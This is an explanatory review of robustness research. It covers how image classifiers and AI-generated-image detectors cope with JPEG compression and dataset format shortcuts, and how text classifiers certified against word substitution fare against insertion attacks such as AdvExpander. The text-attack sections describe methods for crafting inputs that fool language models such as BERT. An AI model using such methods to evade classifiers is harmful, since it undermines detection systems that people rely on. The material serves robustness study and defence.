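Most edits to pictures are not attacks. Phones compress photographs, websites shrink and recompress them, and people post screenshots of the results. The typical case therefore matters more than the worst one, and ordinary JPEG files, unlike the JPEG attack, can test whether compression itself is hard for models. Compression is not especially hard for object recognition, and training on pixel noise makes it easier. Detectors that tell AI-generated images from photographs often fail after compression, though part of that failure comes from flawed training data rather than from compression removing the evidence.

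### Common corruptions and the cost of JPEG

The standard test of typical edits is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from ImageNet's validation photographs. It has 15 corruptions at five severities each: three kinds of noise, four of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and changed brightness) and four digital changes (contrast, elastic warping, pixelation and JPEG). Nobody tunes them to the model under test. A model f gets a score for each corruption c by comparison with AlexNet:

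$$\mathrm{CE}_c(f) = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}(f)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}(\text{AlexNet})}$$

where E is the error rate at severity s. ResNet-50 scores 77% on JPEG and 77% on average over all 15.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors hides how hard each corruption is, so raw accuracy is more useful here. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested a ResNet-50 on twelve of the corruptions. It classified 76.2% of clean images correctly and 66.3% under JPEG, averaged over the severities. Only brightness reduced accuracy less. Accuracy was 57.2% under fog, 44.9% under Gaussian noise and 36.6% under zoom blur. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found that JPEG reduced Inception v3's accuracy more, from 75.9% to 56.2%, but was still the third mildest of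 twelve corruptions. The ranking depends on the severities the benchmark's designers picked, but it doesn't support the claim that compression is especially hard for object recognition.

Both groups also trained networks on Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount to every pixel. This raised accuracy under JPEG from 56.2% to 63.6% for Inception v3 and from 66.3% to 70.0% for ResNet-50. Neither network had trained on deliberately compressed copies, so the gain carried over from training on noise. Yin and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10-C, the small-image version of the benchmark, include adversarial training and AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations. They had removed brightness and contrast changes from AutoAugment. The blur column averages five kinds of blur.

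| Training | Clean | JPEG | Blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 80.1% | 75.1% | 90.0% | 82.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.7% | 90.8% | 80.4% | 71.9% | 57.0% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 85.4% | 81.8% | 72.6% | 77.0% |
| AutoAugment | 96.9% | 81.4% | 86.4% | 94.6% | 95.3% |

JPEG compression lowers the ordinary model's accuracy by 16 points, but the noise-trained model's by only 3 and the adversarially trained model's by only 2. Both kinds of training also improve accuracy on blurred images, but this gain is less general than it looks because most of it comes from glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels and so resembles noise. Under fog and contrast changes, both kinds of training reduce accuracy. Ford and colleagues found that at the highest severity of contrast change, adversarial training cut accuracy from 86% to 55% and noise training cut it to 19%.

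Random noise and adversarial search seem like very different ways to train, yet the table shows a similar pattern of gains and losses for both. Ford and colleagues explain why with a linear classifier. If it errs on a fraction μ of noisy copies of an image, with noise of standard deviation σ per pixel value, then the nearest error lies at distance

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts an error at distance 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, lies 5.54 away. So even rare errors in large random noise imply a much smaller harmful change, and pushing that change further away requires fewer errors in noise. Neural networks are not linear, but the group's measurements on several of them came close to this relation.

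A mild edit can undo a model's protection against another edit. ImageNet-C's public files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so its noisy images contain both edits. When Ford and colleagues added Gaussian noise in memory, without compressing the result, training on noise raised accuracy on the noisy images from 40.3% to 67.5%. On the public files, it raised accuracy only from 36.6% to 40.3%. At the highest severity, the noise-trained model's accuracy was 57% without compression and 10% with it, though a person can barely see the difference between the two versions. Testing each edit separately would have missed this drop almost completely. The noise the model had learned to withstand was independent from pixel to pixel, and compression changes that pattern.

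### The frequency account

Yin and colleagues proposed that frequency separates the corruptions on which noise training improves accuracy from those on which it reduces accuracy. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from gradual changes in brightness across the picture (low frequencies) to differences between neighbouring pixels (high frequencies).

1. They subtracted each clean image from its corrupted version and measured the frequencies in what remained. Gaussian noise has equal strength at all frequencies, while natural images have most of their strength in the low ones, so noise is a relatively high-frequency change. Blur also acts mainly on high frequencies, but fog and contrast changes act mainly on low ones.
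2. They added one wave at a time, always at the same strength, and recorded the errors. The ordinary model was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training made models far less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the lowest.
3. They repeated the test with random noise confined to a band of frequencies. In a narrow band at the bottom, the ordinary model made less than half as many errors as the other two. In the high bands it did much worse than they did.
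4. They put a filter that removes high frequencies in front of a network. Like noise training, it helped against noise and blur and hurt under fog and contrast changes.

Training on noise, on this account, makes a model rely on low frequencies, which protects it against high-frequency edits and exposes it to low-frequency ones. To compare corruptions, the group computed the share of each change that is high-frequency,

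$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}$$

where C(X) is the corrupted image and H keeps only the highest frequencies. The larger this share, the more noise training and adversarial training tended to help.

The account predicts that training on low-frequency noise will help against fog. Yin and colleagues tested this by making noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Training on it lowered accuracy under the heaviest fog from 74.3% to 46.3%, even though the model became more robust to single low-frequency waves. They suspect that a model can ignore high frequencies without losing much, but can't do the same with low frequencies because they contain most of the picture.

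Reliance on low frequencies cannot be the whole reason noise training helps with JPEG. JPEG rounds high frequencies more coarsely, which puts much of the damage there, so a model that ignores them should do well. On CIFAR-10, the filter from step 4 raised accuracy under JPEG from 80.1% to 84.1%, but noise training reached 90.8%. On ImageNet, the filter lowered accuracy under JPEG from 66.3% to 56.9%, a bigger loss than on clean images. Perhaps noise training also teaches a model to tolerate small errors at every frequency, which are roughly what rounding produces. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) report in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on its dataset, architecture and training method, so results from one network may not apply to another.

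The same measurements are evidence against using JPEG as a defence. Several groups had proposed compressing every input to remove adversarial noise, but Yin and colleagues point out that an ordinary model also has errors at low frequencies, which an attacker can search for and compression does not remove.

### Similar to a person, similar to a network

Frequency is one way to judge whether two edits are alike. How similar they look to people is a poor substitute, as Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) showed in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* with two kinds of noise. Uniform noise adds a random amount to each pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. Both look like television static to a person. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs sorted into 16 broad classes. The photographs were altered with eight kinds of distortion,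 including one of the two noises but not the other. The network did well on all eight but classified only 11% to 14% of images correctly under the noise it had not seen. Guessing would get 6.25% right, and a network trained on that noise got more than 70% right.

Training on one kind of noise does sometimes help with another. In Ford and colleagues' experiment, training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy under impulse noise, a coloured form of salt-and-pepper, from 38.0% to 66.4%. The two studies used different noise levels, and Geirhos and colleagues also converted their uniform-noise images to greyscale and cut their contrast to 30%, so it is hard to say which difference matters.

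Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured similarity from the network's side. They described an edit t by f(t), the average shift it causes in the last hidden layer of a network trained without special edits. The distance from a set A of training edits to a test corruption c is then

$$d = \min_{a \in A}\,\big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}[f(c)]\big\rVert$$

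The minimum means that only the closest training edit counts. This choice followed an experiment that mixed impulse noise and motion blur in training. Errors under impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise, so a network can apparently learn an edit from rare examples.

They then trained CIFAR-10 networks on all 512 combinations of nine simple transformations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the error rate was above 0.6. Some of the close pairs were unexpected. For example, overlaying shifted copies of an image produces something much like motion blur, so a developer can exclude motion blur from training, label it "never trained on", and still have prepared the model for it.

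To measure how much such resemblance had inflated existing methods' results, Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark from ten corruptions far from those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same error on both (58.1% on the old set, 57.7% on the new). Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, had 49.3% error on the old set and 56.6% on the new, so it lost nearly all its benefit. AugMix went from 49.2% to 52.4% and kept more than half. Robust models that did not depend on special training edits showed no consistent drop. Training on a wider range of edits seems to help mostly because it raises the chance that one of them is close to the unseen edit. It does not guarantee a close match for any particular edit. AutoAugment had the best average in Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison but gained only about one point under JPEG.

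### Detecting generated images

A detector of AI-generated images has to tell a synthetic dog from a photographed one, usually by faint evidence such as a regular pattern left when a generator enlarges a small internal image. JPEG compression can erase these signals because it rounds small values to zero.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, trained a ResNet-50 on 720,000 images, half real and half from one generator, ProGAN, and tested it on images from eleven generators. In some versions they blurred the training images, compressed them at JPEG qualities from 30 to 100, or did both, applying each edit with a probability of 50%. They scored the detector by average precision, which reflects how consistently it ranks fakes above real images; chance is 50%. The table gives results on test images without added blur or compression.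 Among the generators, SAN sharpens low-resolution photographs and DeepFake swaps faces.

| Training edits | Mean, 11 generators | GauGAN | SAN | DeepFake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 67.0% | 93.6% | 98.2% |
| Blur | 84.4% | 74.7% | 53.7% | 95.1% |
| JPEG | 93.0% | 97.5% | 78.1% | 88.1% |
| Blur and JPEG | 90.8% | 98.1% | 63.9% | 66.3% |

Training on compressed images helped with some unfamiliar generators even when the test images were not compressed. But training on blurred images reduced the score on SAN almost to chance. SAN's output differs from a real photograph only in fine detail, and blurring the training images keeps the detector from learning to use that detail. The score also fell on DeepFake, which Wang and colleagues could not explain.

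Blurring or compressing the test images as well made the detector trained without these edits worse on every dataset. Training on both edits was usually best or close to it. Most of this robustness is to edits used in training. On new ProGAN images the score stayed at 100% even after the edits, so at least that generator's traces are not all in the finest detail.

A related detector, which identifies faces altered in Photoshop, shows transfer more clearly. *Detecting Photoshopped Faces by Scripting Photoshop* (2019) reports that training it on JPEG compression and other edits, but not blur, made it more resistant to blur, although strong blur still reduced its performance to chance.

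### A shortcut in the training data

Some detectors fail after compression mainly because they have learned to associate JPEG with real photographs, rather than because compression has removed evidence. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, noticed that common datasets store real photographs as JPEGs and generated images as PNGs, which are lossless. A detector trained on such data can score well by recognising JPEG. In GenImage, a large dataset they examined, the real photographs come from ImageNet and are mostly JPEGs at quality 96. Detectors trained on GenImage began to call fakes real once the fakes were compressed, even at quality 95.

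Compression may also have produced that result by erasing a generator's traces. Grommelt and colleagues therefore ran the test on real photographs, which have no such traces. They gave uncompressed portraits from the FFHQ collection to a detector trained on GenImage's Midjourney images. It classified 80.5% of them as real before compression, 94.8% after compression at quality 95, and all of them at quality 60. The detector used signs of JPEG compression as evidence that an image was real.

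They then retrained on real and fake images, all at quality 96. The table shows accuracy averaged over all pairs of training and test generators. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

| JPEG quality in the test | Original training data | All at quality 96 |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 53.9% | 67.2% |
| 80 | 50.6% | 59.4% |
| 60 | 50.6% | 55.1% |

Removing the shortcut gained 13 points under light compression but less than 5 under heavy compression. The remaining decline, from 67.2% to 55.1%, is better evidence that JPEG damages the information used for detection, though these detectors were trained at only one JPEG quality. The loss also varies by generator. The BigGAN detector's performance barely fell down to quality 60, whereas its earlier version had classified every BigGAN image as real at quality 95.

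The problem has persisted since it was discovered. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a test set in which all the real images share one JPEG rounding table and all the fakes share another, so a program could use the file header alone to tell real from fake. The detectors in that study failed badly on a second set made of screenshots. Taking a screenshot rescales and recompresses the image, which may have removed the shortcut, but the detectors may also have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar.

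Dataset bias and small design choices can make compression look helpful. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) examines a method that passes an image through a generator's own compressor and measures how much the image changes. The score is the probability that the method ranks a random fake above a random real image. Between untouched files and JPEG quality 50, the score rose from 0.740 to 0.762 when the network measuring the change was AlexNet, but fell from 0.825 to 0.776 when it was VGG. One remedy is to test on real and fake images with similar formats and compression. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) uses a set with both classes in raw format, and a version of GenImage whose fakes have JPEG qualities close to those of the real photographs.

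### How much evidence survives

Visibility partly explains the contrast between the two tasks. An object's class is visible and a generator's traces mostly are not, so a codec that keeps what people see and discards what they don't could preserve image recognition but ruin fake-image detection. Both halves of this explanation need qualification, however.

Object recognition models can use detail that people can barely see. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet models on images with the low frequencies removed, which left only such detail, and still got above 50% accuracy. Photographs also contain plenty of coarser evidence, which protects recognition under compression, and training on noisy images can shift a model towards it.

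Some faint traces survive JPEG compression. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) tested real photographs passed through the part of Stable Diffusion that turns internal codes into pixels. This step leaves an unusual rise in strength at the highest frequencies. Compression weakened the rise, but it was still clearly visible at quality 60.

Detectors differ greatly in how well they use what remains after compression. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) compares five detectors, including CuRe, which it introduces, on 20 sets of generated images without retraining any for the edits. The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on real and fake images.

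| Detector | JPEG quality 100 | Quality 70 | Quality 30 | Half size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 74.7% | 73.2% | 64.8% | 71.2% |
| DRCT | 73.4% | 71.1% | 64.7% | 63.1% |
| DDA | 85.0% | 77.2% | 70.5% | 75.4% |
| GAPL | 91.3% | 85.8% | 74.7% | 92.7% |
| CuRe | 92.8% | 92.7% | 90.4% | 92.2% |

CuRe loses only 2.4 points at quality 30, where GAPL loses 16.6. If the files contain no format shortcut, CuRe's result shows that enough evidence survives heavy compression for a detector to work. GAPL works well on half-size images, but DRCT loses more from shrinking than from heavy compression, so compression is not always the harder edit, even within this task.

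*TextRich* (2026) tested detectors on AI-made posters, screenshots and other images full of text. JPEG compression reduced the accuracy of the best detector, NPR, but blur made almost no difference. Blur also removes fine detail, so losing detail probably doesn't fully explain the harm from JPEG. JPEG may also add misleading patterns. File format could play a part too, because the dataset stores its fakes as PNGs and some of its real images as JPEGs.

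Steering a detector away from fine texture can help it handle compressed images, but not always when compression is heavier. *FAIR* (2026) does this with an addition to existing detectors that favours large-scale structure. The addition raised the accuracy of one detector, PatchCraft, by 18.6 points at JPEG quality 95 but lowered it at quality 50. It helped another detector, AIDE, at every quality tested.

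Pictures on social media usually go through several edits in a row. In *Déjà VAE* (2026), resizing an image once and then saving it as a JPEG lowered trained detectors' scores by 19 to 27 points, as did mild blur. The study also found that a widely used benchmark overstates how well detectors do on images in circulation. Newer tests are designed to correct for this. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) applies 36 kinds of edit that imitate how images change as they circulate, and *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) collects images from posts people have shared, which may have been compressed, screenshotted or rephotographed.

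### When the codec is itself a neural network

JPEG AI, which became an international standard in February 2025, further weakens the explanation because it adds misleading traces to real photographs. One neural network turns the picture into a compact set of numbers, the codec rounds and stores them, and a second network rebuilds the picture by enlarging a small internal representation, much as an image generator does. Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues (2024), in *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?*, found that this leaves peaks in the frequencies of real photographs that are similar to those in generated images, but fainter.

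They ran nine versions of published detectors on real and generated images before and after JPEG AI, leaving out datasets on which a detector already did poorly. Bits per pixel measure the size of the compressed file, so a lower number means stronger compression. These are the medians of the nine results:

| Bits per pixel | Real photographs called fake | Fakes called real |
|---|---|---|
| Original files | 4% | 23% |
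| 1.0 | 8% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 22% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 15% |
| 0.12 | 72% | 7% |

Images compressed to 0.5 bits per pixel score 0.99 out of 1 on a standard measure of visual similarity to the originals, but the typical detector labels more than a third of real photographs as fake. At this bit rate, one detector flagged 2% of real photographs and another flagged 98%. The detectors miss fewer fakes at the lowest bit rates only because they label nearly everything as fake.

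Detectors trained on GenImage made the opposite error, treating ordinary JPEG as a sign that an image was real, and Cannas and colleagues also found that the two formats had opposite effects. A detector can therefore do well on ordinary JPEG and still label a genuine photograph saved in the new format as fake, an error that is worse for the accused owner than a missed fake.

The mistake may be correctable. Cannas and colleagues' preliminary tests suggest that adding JPEG AI images to the training data helps. The codec's rounding also leaves its own trace, which *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* (2025) uses to distinguish AI-compressed images from AI-generated ones.

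## Text classifiers trained against word substitution and attacked by insertion

Most research on robust text classifiers has studied word substitution, which leaves the rest of the text in place, and some of it offers mathematical guarantees. Little of that protection seems to carry over to insertion, although the main experiment on the question was too weak to rule out moderate transfer.

### A guarantee for every combination of synonyms

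In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let an attacker replace every word of a text at once. Each word has up to eight substitutes, the words whose vectors (lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together) are nearest to its own. A language model rules out replacements that make the text much less plausible. The median review in IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, still has 10³¹ allowed versions, too many to test one by one.

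Giving a word and its substitutes the same vector would make the swaps harmless, but synonyms form chains. If every chain shared a vector, 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary would become indistinguishable, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Jia and colleagues instead used interval bound propagation, which follows ranges of numbers through the network:

1. For each word in the text, find the smallest and largest value that any of its substitutes (or the word itself) has in each coordinate of the vector. These ranges form a box that contains every allowed vector, along with many points that match no word.
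2. Pass the boxes through each layer. For a weighted sum with weights a and constant b, where input j lies between l and u, the largest possible result is

$$\sum_{a_j>0} a_j u_j+\sum_{a_j<0} a_j l_j+b$$

and exchanging u and l gives the smallest.

3. Where a layer applies a function that never decreases, apply it to both ends of the range. Where a layer multiplies two uncertain numbers, the extremes are among the four products of their end points.
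4. Read off the range of the final score. If all of it lies on the correct side, the classifier is right on every combination of substitutes, and the text has a certificate.

Suppose word vectors have two coordinates, with "good" at (1.0, 0.2), "great" at (1.4, 0.5) and "fine" at (0.8, 0.1). The classifier computes twice the first coordinate minus three times the second and calls the text positive if the result is above zero. The three words score 1.4, 1.3 and 1.3. The box containing all three words runs from 0.8 to 1.4 in the first coordinate and from 0.1 to 0.5 in the second, so the calculated range of scores is 0.1 to 2.5. The lower end is just above zero, so the text is narrowly certified. The gap between the calculated range and the actual scores can grow from layer to layer, so a robust model may still fail certification.

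Training therefore has to tighten the ranges. It minimises a weighted average of the ordinary loss and the calculated upper limit on the loss, starting with shrunken boxes and gradually enlarging them. The network also learns to rearrange the word vectors so that synonyms fit into small boxes. Without that step, no convolutional network (one that reads short runs of words) exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy.

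A convolutional network with certified training classified 75.0% of 1,000 reviews correctly when a genetic algorithm searched for harmful combinations of word substitutions, and it had certificates for 74.2%. Its true worst-case accuracy must lie between these two figures. Under the same attack, an ordinary network classified 7.9% correctly, and one trained on four randomly altered copies of each review classified 35.2% correctly. Certified training lowered accuracy on unedited reviews from 89% to 81%.

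The guarantee has one box for each word of the original text and covers only texts whose words fit those boxes in order. In "a good film", the second box holds "good" and its synonyms, and the third holds "film" and its synonyms. In "a truly good film", "truly" is in the second place and "good" is in the third, so neither fits, and the fourth word has no box. A classifier that averages its word vectors ignores position, but the certificate doesn't limit what "truly" adds to the average. Jia and colleagues left insertions and deletions to future work.

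### An attack that lengthens sentences

*AdvExpander* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) attacks classifiers by inserting modifiers into the text. It needs only the classifier's answers and confidence scores. It parses the text and uses hand-written rules to find phrases that can take an adverb phrase, a prepositional phrase, an appositive or a clause. A generative network then generates modifiers, such as "whom I interviewed" after "most people". The attack searches the network's internal codes for modifiers that lower the classifier's confidence in the right answer. It keeps expanding phrases until the answer changes or it reaches its insertion limit, which is five for a film review.

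An added phrase can change a text's meaning, so Shao and colleagues asked people to label 200 reviews that BERT, a widely used language model, had misclassified after phrases were inserted. The majority answer matched the original label for 88.0% of the reviews before insertion and 84.5% after, so most insertions did not change the label people chose.

They ran the attack and three word-substitution attacks (PWWS, TextFooler and BERT-Attack) on 1,000 IMDB reviews. The certified model is one of Jia and colleagues' networks.

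| Classifier | Unedited | PWWS | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | AdvExpander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 90.0% | 7.9% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| BERT | 92.0% | 29.1% | 14.3% | 12.1% | 16.4% |
| Certified against substitution | 79.3% | 14.8% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 6.6% |

The certified model outperforms the ordinary convolutional network under all three substitution attacks but does worse than it under insertion. Length alone does not explain the errors, because successful attacks added about 30 words to reviews of roughly 240, and the certified model classified 78.8% of naturally long reviews correctly.

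The certified model's lower starting accuracy explains a little of its deficit under AdvExpander, where it keeps 8% of its original correct answers and the ordinary network keeps 12%. Under TextFooler, the certified model keeps 13% and the ordinary network less than 1%. A bigger problem is that the two networks differ in design as well as training, and Shao and colleagues give the certified model's simple architecture as a reason for its weakness. Without results for that same architecture trained in the ordinary way, nobody can tell whether certified training helped against insertion, hurt, or made no difference. The result still shows that a model with a strong guarantee against substitution can be very weak against insertion.

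The certified model scored only 10.0% under TextFooler, far below 74.2%. The certificate rules out errors within its own synonym lists, so TextFooler must have succeeded mostly with words outside them. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) found that changing the list is enough to lose much of a defence's benefit. They trained BERT to sort news articles by topic and attacked it with TextFooler. Ordinary BERT got 19.1% right.

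| Defence | Trained with the attacker's synonyms | Trained with other synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% |
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% |

All three defences lost more than half their gain over ordinary BERT when their synonym list differed from the attacker's, so robustness does not fully carry over even from one set of synonyms to another. A method that uses no list did better, at 51.5%. It trains against harmful shifts of the word vectors in any direction.

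### Training on one attack and testing on the other

Shao and colleagues also ran the most direct test of transfer, using SNLI, a task in which a classifier decides whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another. They retrained RE2, a network designed for comparing two sentences, with 80,000 extra examples from TextFooler, 80,000 from AdvExpander, or both sets. Each row below compares a retrained model with the original under the same attack.

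| Added to training | Attack in the test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Insertion | 23.8% | 24.1% |
| Insertion | Substitution | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| Insertion | Insertion | 23.8% | 30.0% |
| Both | Insertion | 23.8% | 30.8% |
| Both | Substitution | 2.9% | 7.4% |

The two cross-training gains are 0.3 and 0.2 points. With about 10,000 test pairs, 0.3 points is about 30 pairs, which could easily be due to chance.

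But even direct training on insertions gained only 6.2 points against them, so transfer at half that strength would have been worth about 3 points. The training was mild. The extra examples made up about an eighth of the enlarged training set, and Shao and colleagues note that more of them would further improve robustness. They also prepared the examples in advance, whereas full adversarial training keeps searching for edits that fool the current model. The experiment is good evidence that this much substitution training does not help RE2 against insertion. It is weaker evidence about what strong training would do, and all these networks are much smaller than current language models.

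A separate comparison doesn't depend on training against attacks. BERT correctly classified 91.3% of unedited pairs of Quora questions as paraphrases or not. BERT-Attack, which substitutes words, reduced this to 36.6%. Accuracy fell to 32.8% when the attacker could also try TextFooler, another substitution attack, and to 22.7% when the attacker could instead add AdvExpander, which inserts text. AdvExpander had the larger effect even though it is weaker than TextFooler on its own (44.2% against 38.1%). If success with one attack were unrelated to success with another, accuracy would have fallen to about 15% with TextFooler added and 18% with AdvExpander added. The two substitution attacks therefore largely succeed on the same pairs, while insertion often succeeds on different ones. This makes it less surprising that training a classifier against substitution leaves it vulnerable to insertion.

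### Naming the operations in advance

If protection against one kind of edit does not carry over to others, a developer can list the expected edits and train on all of them. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, designed a small language for such lists. Each entry has a pattern for where an edit may apply, a rule for what it puts there, and a maximum number of uses. For example, an entry that deletes up to two common function words can leave "They are at school" unchanged or turn it into "They at school", "They are school" or "They school".

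Their training method, A3T, has to deal with the limit in Jia and colleagues' certificates, because intervals only work for edits that preserve length. It therefore splits the list. A search first looks for the most harmful insertions and deletions and keeps the two worst texts. Around each of these, intervals cover all the substitutions. The quantity to minimise is

$$\max_{z\,\in\,\text{search}(x)} \overline{L}(z)$$

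where z is a text that the search found and L̄(z) is the calculated upper limit on the loss over every allowed substitution in z. Since the search may miss the worst insertion, the result is not a certificate.

A sentence counted as correct only if the classifier was right on every allowed version of it, which the researchers checked by listing them all. The table gives results for a network that judges sentences from film reviews. HotFlip training uses search alone for all the operations. Each operation may apply up to twice.

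| Allowed edits | Ordinary training | HotFlip training | A3T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete function words, swap synonyms | 64.4% | 68.3% | 71.2% |
| Duplicate words, swap synonyms | 47.9% | 56.0% | 62.7% |
| All three | 42.4% | 51.0% | 59.8% |

Clean accuracy fell from 82.4% to between 77.7% and 79.9%. Gains were larger for a network that reads individual letters, whose accuracy on the same kind of sentences rose from 24.4% to 55.2% when the attack could insert one letter and substitute one letter. RE2's poor results from insertion training therefore don't reflect a general limit, since classifiers can learn to withstand at least narrow kinds of insertion, such as a repeated word or an extra letter from a neighbouring key.

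These experiments tested only operations used in training, so they measure direct protection and not transfer. Some did allow more edits than the model had been trained on. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni took a model trained on up to two duplicated words and up to two synonyms, then tested it while raising one limit at a time from one to four. Accuracy fell by 11.4% when they allowed more duplicates, which add words, but by only 1.9% when they allowed more synonyms. The other training methods lost more in both tests. Training on a few operations can therefore leave a model vulnerable to larger numbers of the same kinds of edit.

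Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, went further and built a certificate for each of four operations: substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion. They used randomized smoothing, in which a classifier votes on many randomly altered copies of a text. If one answer wins by a wide enough margin, no edit below a certain size can change the outcome. Each operation gets its own kind of random alteration:

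- For substitution, the method replaces words with synonyms, choosing close ones more often.
- For reordering, it shuffles words within groups.
- For insertion, it shuffles the whole text and adds normally distributed noise to the word vectors.
- For deletion, it shuffles the whole text and blanks out words at random.

The shuffling is how the method copes with shifted positions. The classifier reads a fixed number of places, so inserting two words pushes two words or blanks off the end. *Text-CRS* treats this as overwriting the last two places with the new words and then moving them to where they belong. The insertion becomes a change of values plus a reordering, and smoothing can handle each. For the change of values, the certified size is

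$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the two leading answers. With σ = 1 and a vote of 90% to 10%, R is 1.28.

R is a distance between word vectors, not a number of words, so the insertion certificate is weaker than it sounds. With BERT and R = 2, it covers about 53% of random insertions if the new words come from the five nearest neighbours of existing ones, and about 11% if they come from the fifty nearest. It probably wouldn't cover most of the modifiers that AdvExpander inserts. Shuffling also discards word order. This matters little for film reviews, where BERT was still certified on 91.8% of texts with every word shuffled, but it would presumably matter more on a task like SNLI, where word order can determine which sentence implies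 the other.

The same study tested SAFER, which smooths over synonyms only, against five attacks. The results below, averaged over three datasets and two types of network, seem at first to contradict the finding that protection against substitution does not transfer.

| Defence | Substitution | Reordering | Synonym insertion | BERT-based insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 86.5% | 80.0% | 71.8% | 75.7% | 66.8% |
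| Text-CRS, one certificate per operation | 88.0% | 86.9% | 79.3% | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| Text-CRS, insertion certificate throughout | 78.1% | 86.2% | 79.3% | 77.1% | 69.9% |

Zhang, Hong and colleagues made the texts by attacking an ordinary classifier and kept only those that fooled it, so that classifier scores 0% in every column. SAFER scores more than 70 points higher against insertion, but nobody searched for insertions that fool SAFER. A second ordinary classifier, trained separately, might also get many of these texts right, and without that comparison we cannot count the 70 points as transfer. AdvExpander attacked each model directly, which is a much harder test.

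Despite this weakness, the last row is useful because it combines noise on the vectors with full shuffling. In principle this combination also covers the other three operations, so one certificate can serve for all four. It scores about 10 points lower against substitution and 7 lower against deletion than certificates made for those operations. Huang and colleagues' *RS-Del* also covers several operations with one certificate. It deletes parts of the input at random and measures its guarantee in edit distance.

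### Typing errors in machine translation

Translation offers cleaner evidence on whether training on one kind of edit prepares a model for another, because researchers have tested most of the pairings. These edits are random, not worst-case, and they change letters instead of words. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) trained a network that builds each word's representation from its letters. They altered the French input in one of several ways and measured the English output in BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. "Swap" exchanges two neighbouring letters in a word, "scramble" puts all its letters in random order, "keyboard" replaces one letter with an adjacent key, and "natural" replaces words with misspellings that people had made.

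| Training text | Clean | Swap | Scramble | Keyboard | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 10.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Swap | 39.0 | 42.6 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
| Scramble | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard | 38.5 | 10.6 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Natural | 28.8 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Scramble, keyboard and natural | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Training on scrambled words raises the score on swapped letters from 10.5 to 39.5, but training on swaps barely helps with scrambling. A swap is one possible scramble, so training on scrambles also covers swaps. When neither kind of error includes the other, training on one has almost no benefit for the other, and scrambling even lowers the score on keyboard errors from 8.3 to 3.1. Belinkov and Bisk's measurements suggest why. After training on scrambled words, the network's filters give nearly equal weight to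 every letter position, so they more or less add up the letters and ignore their order, which is no help when a letter is wrong. One network can still learn several kinds of error, as the last row shows, but its score on clean text falls by 5.5 points.

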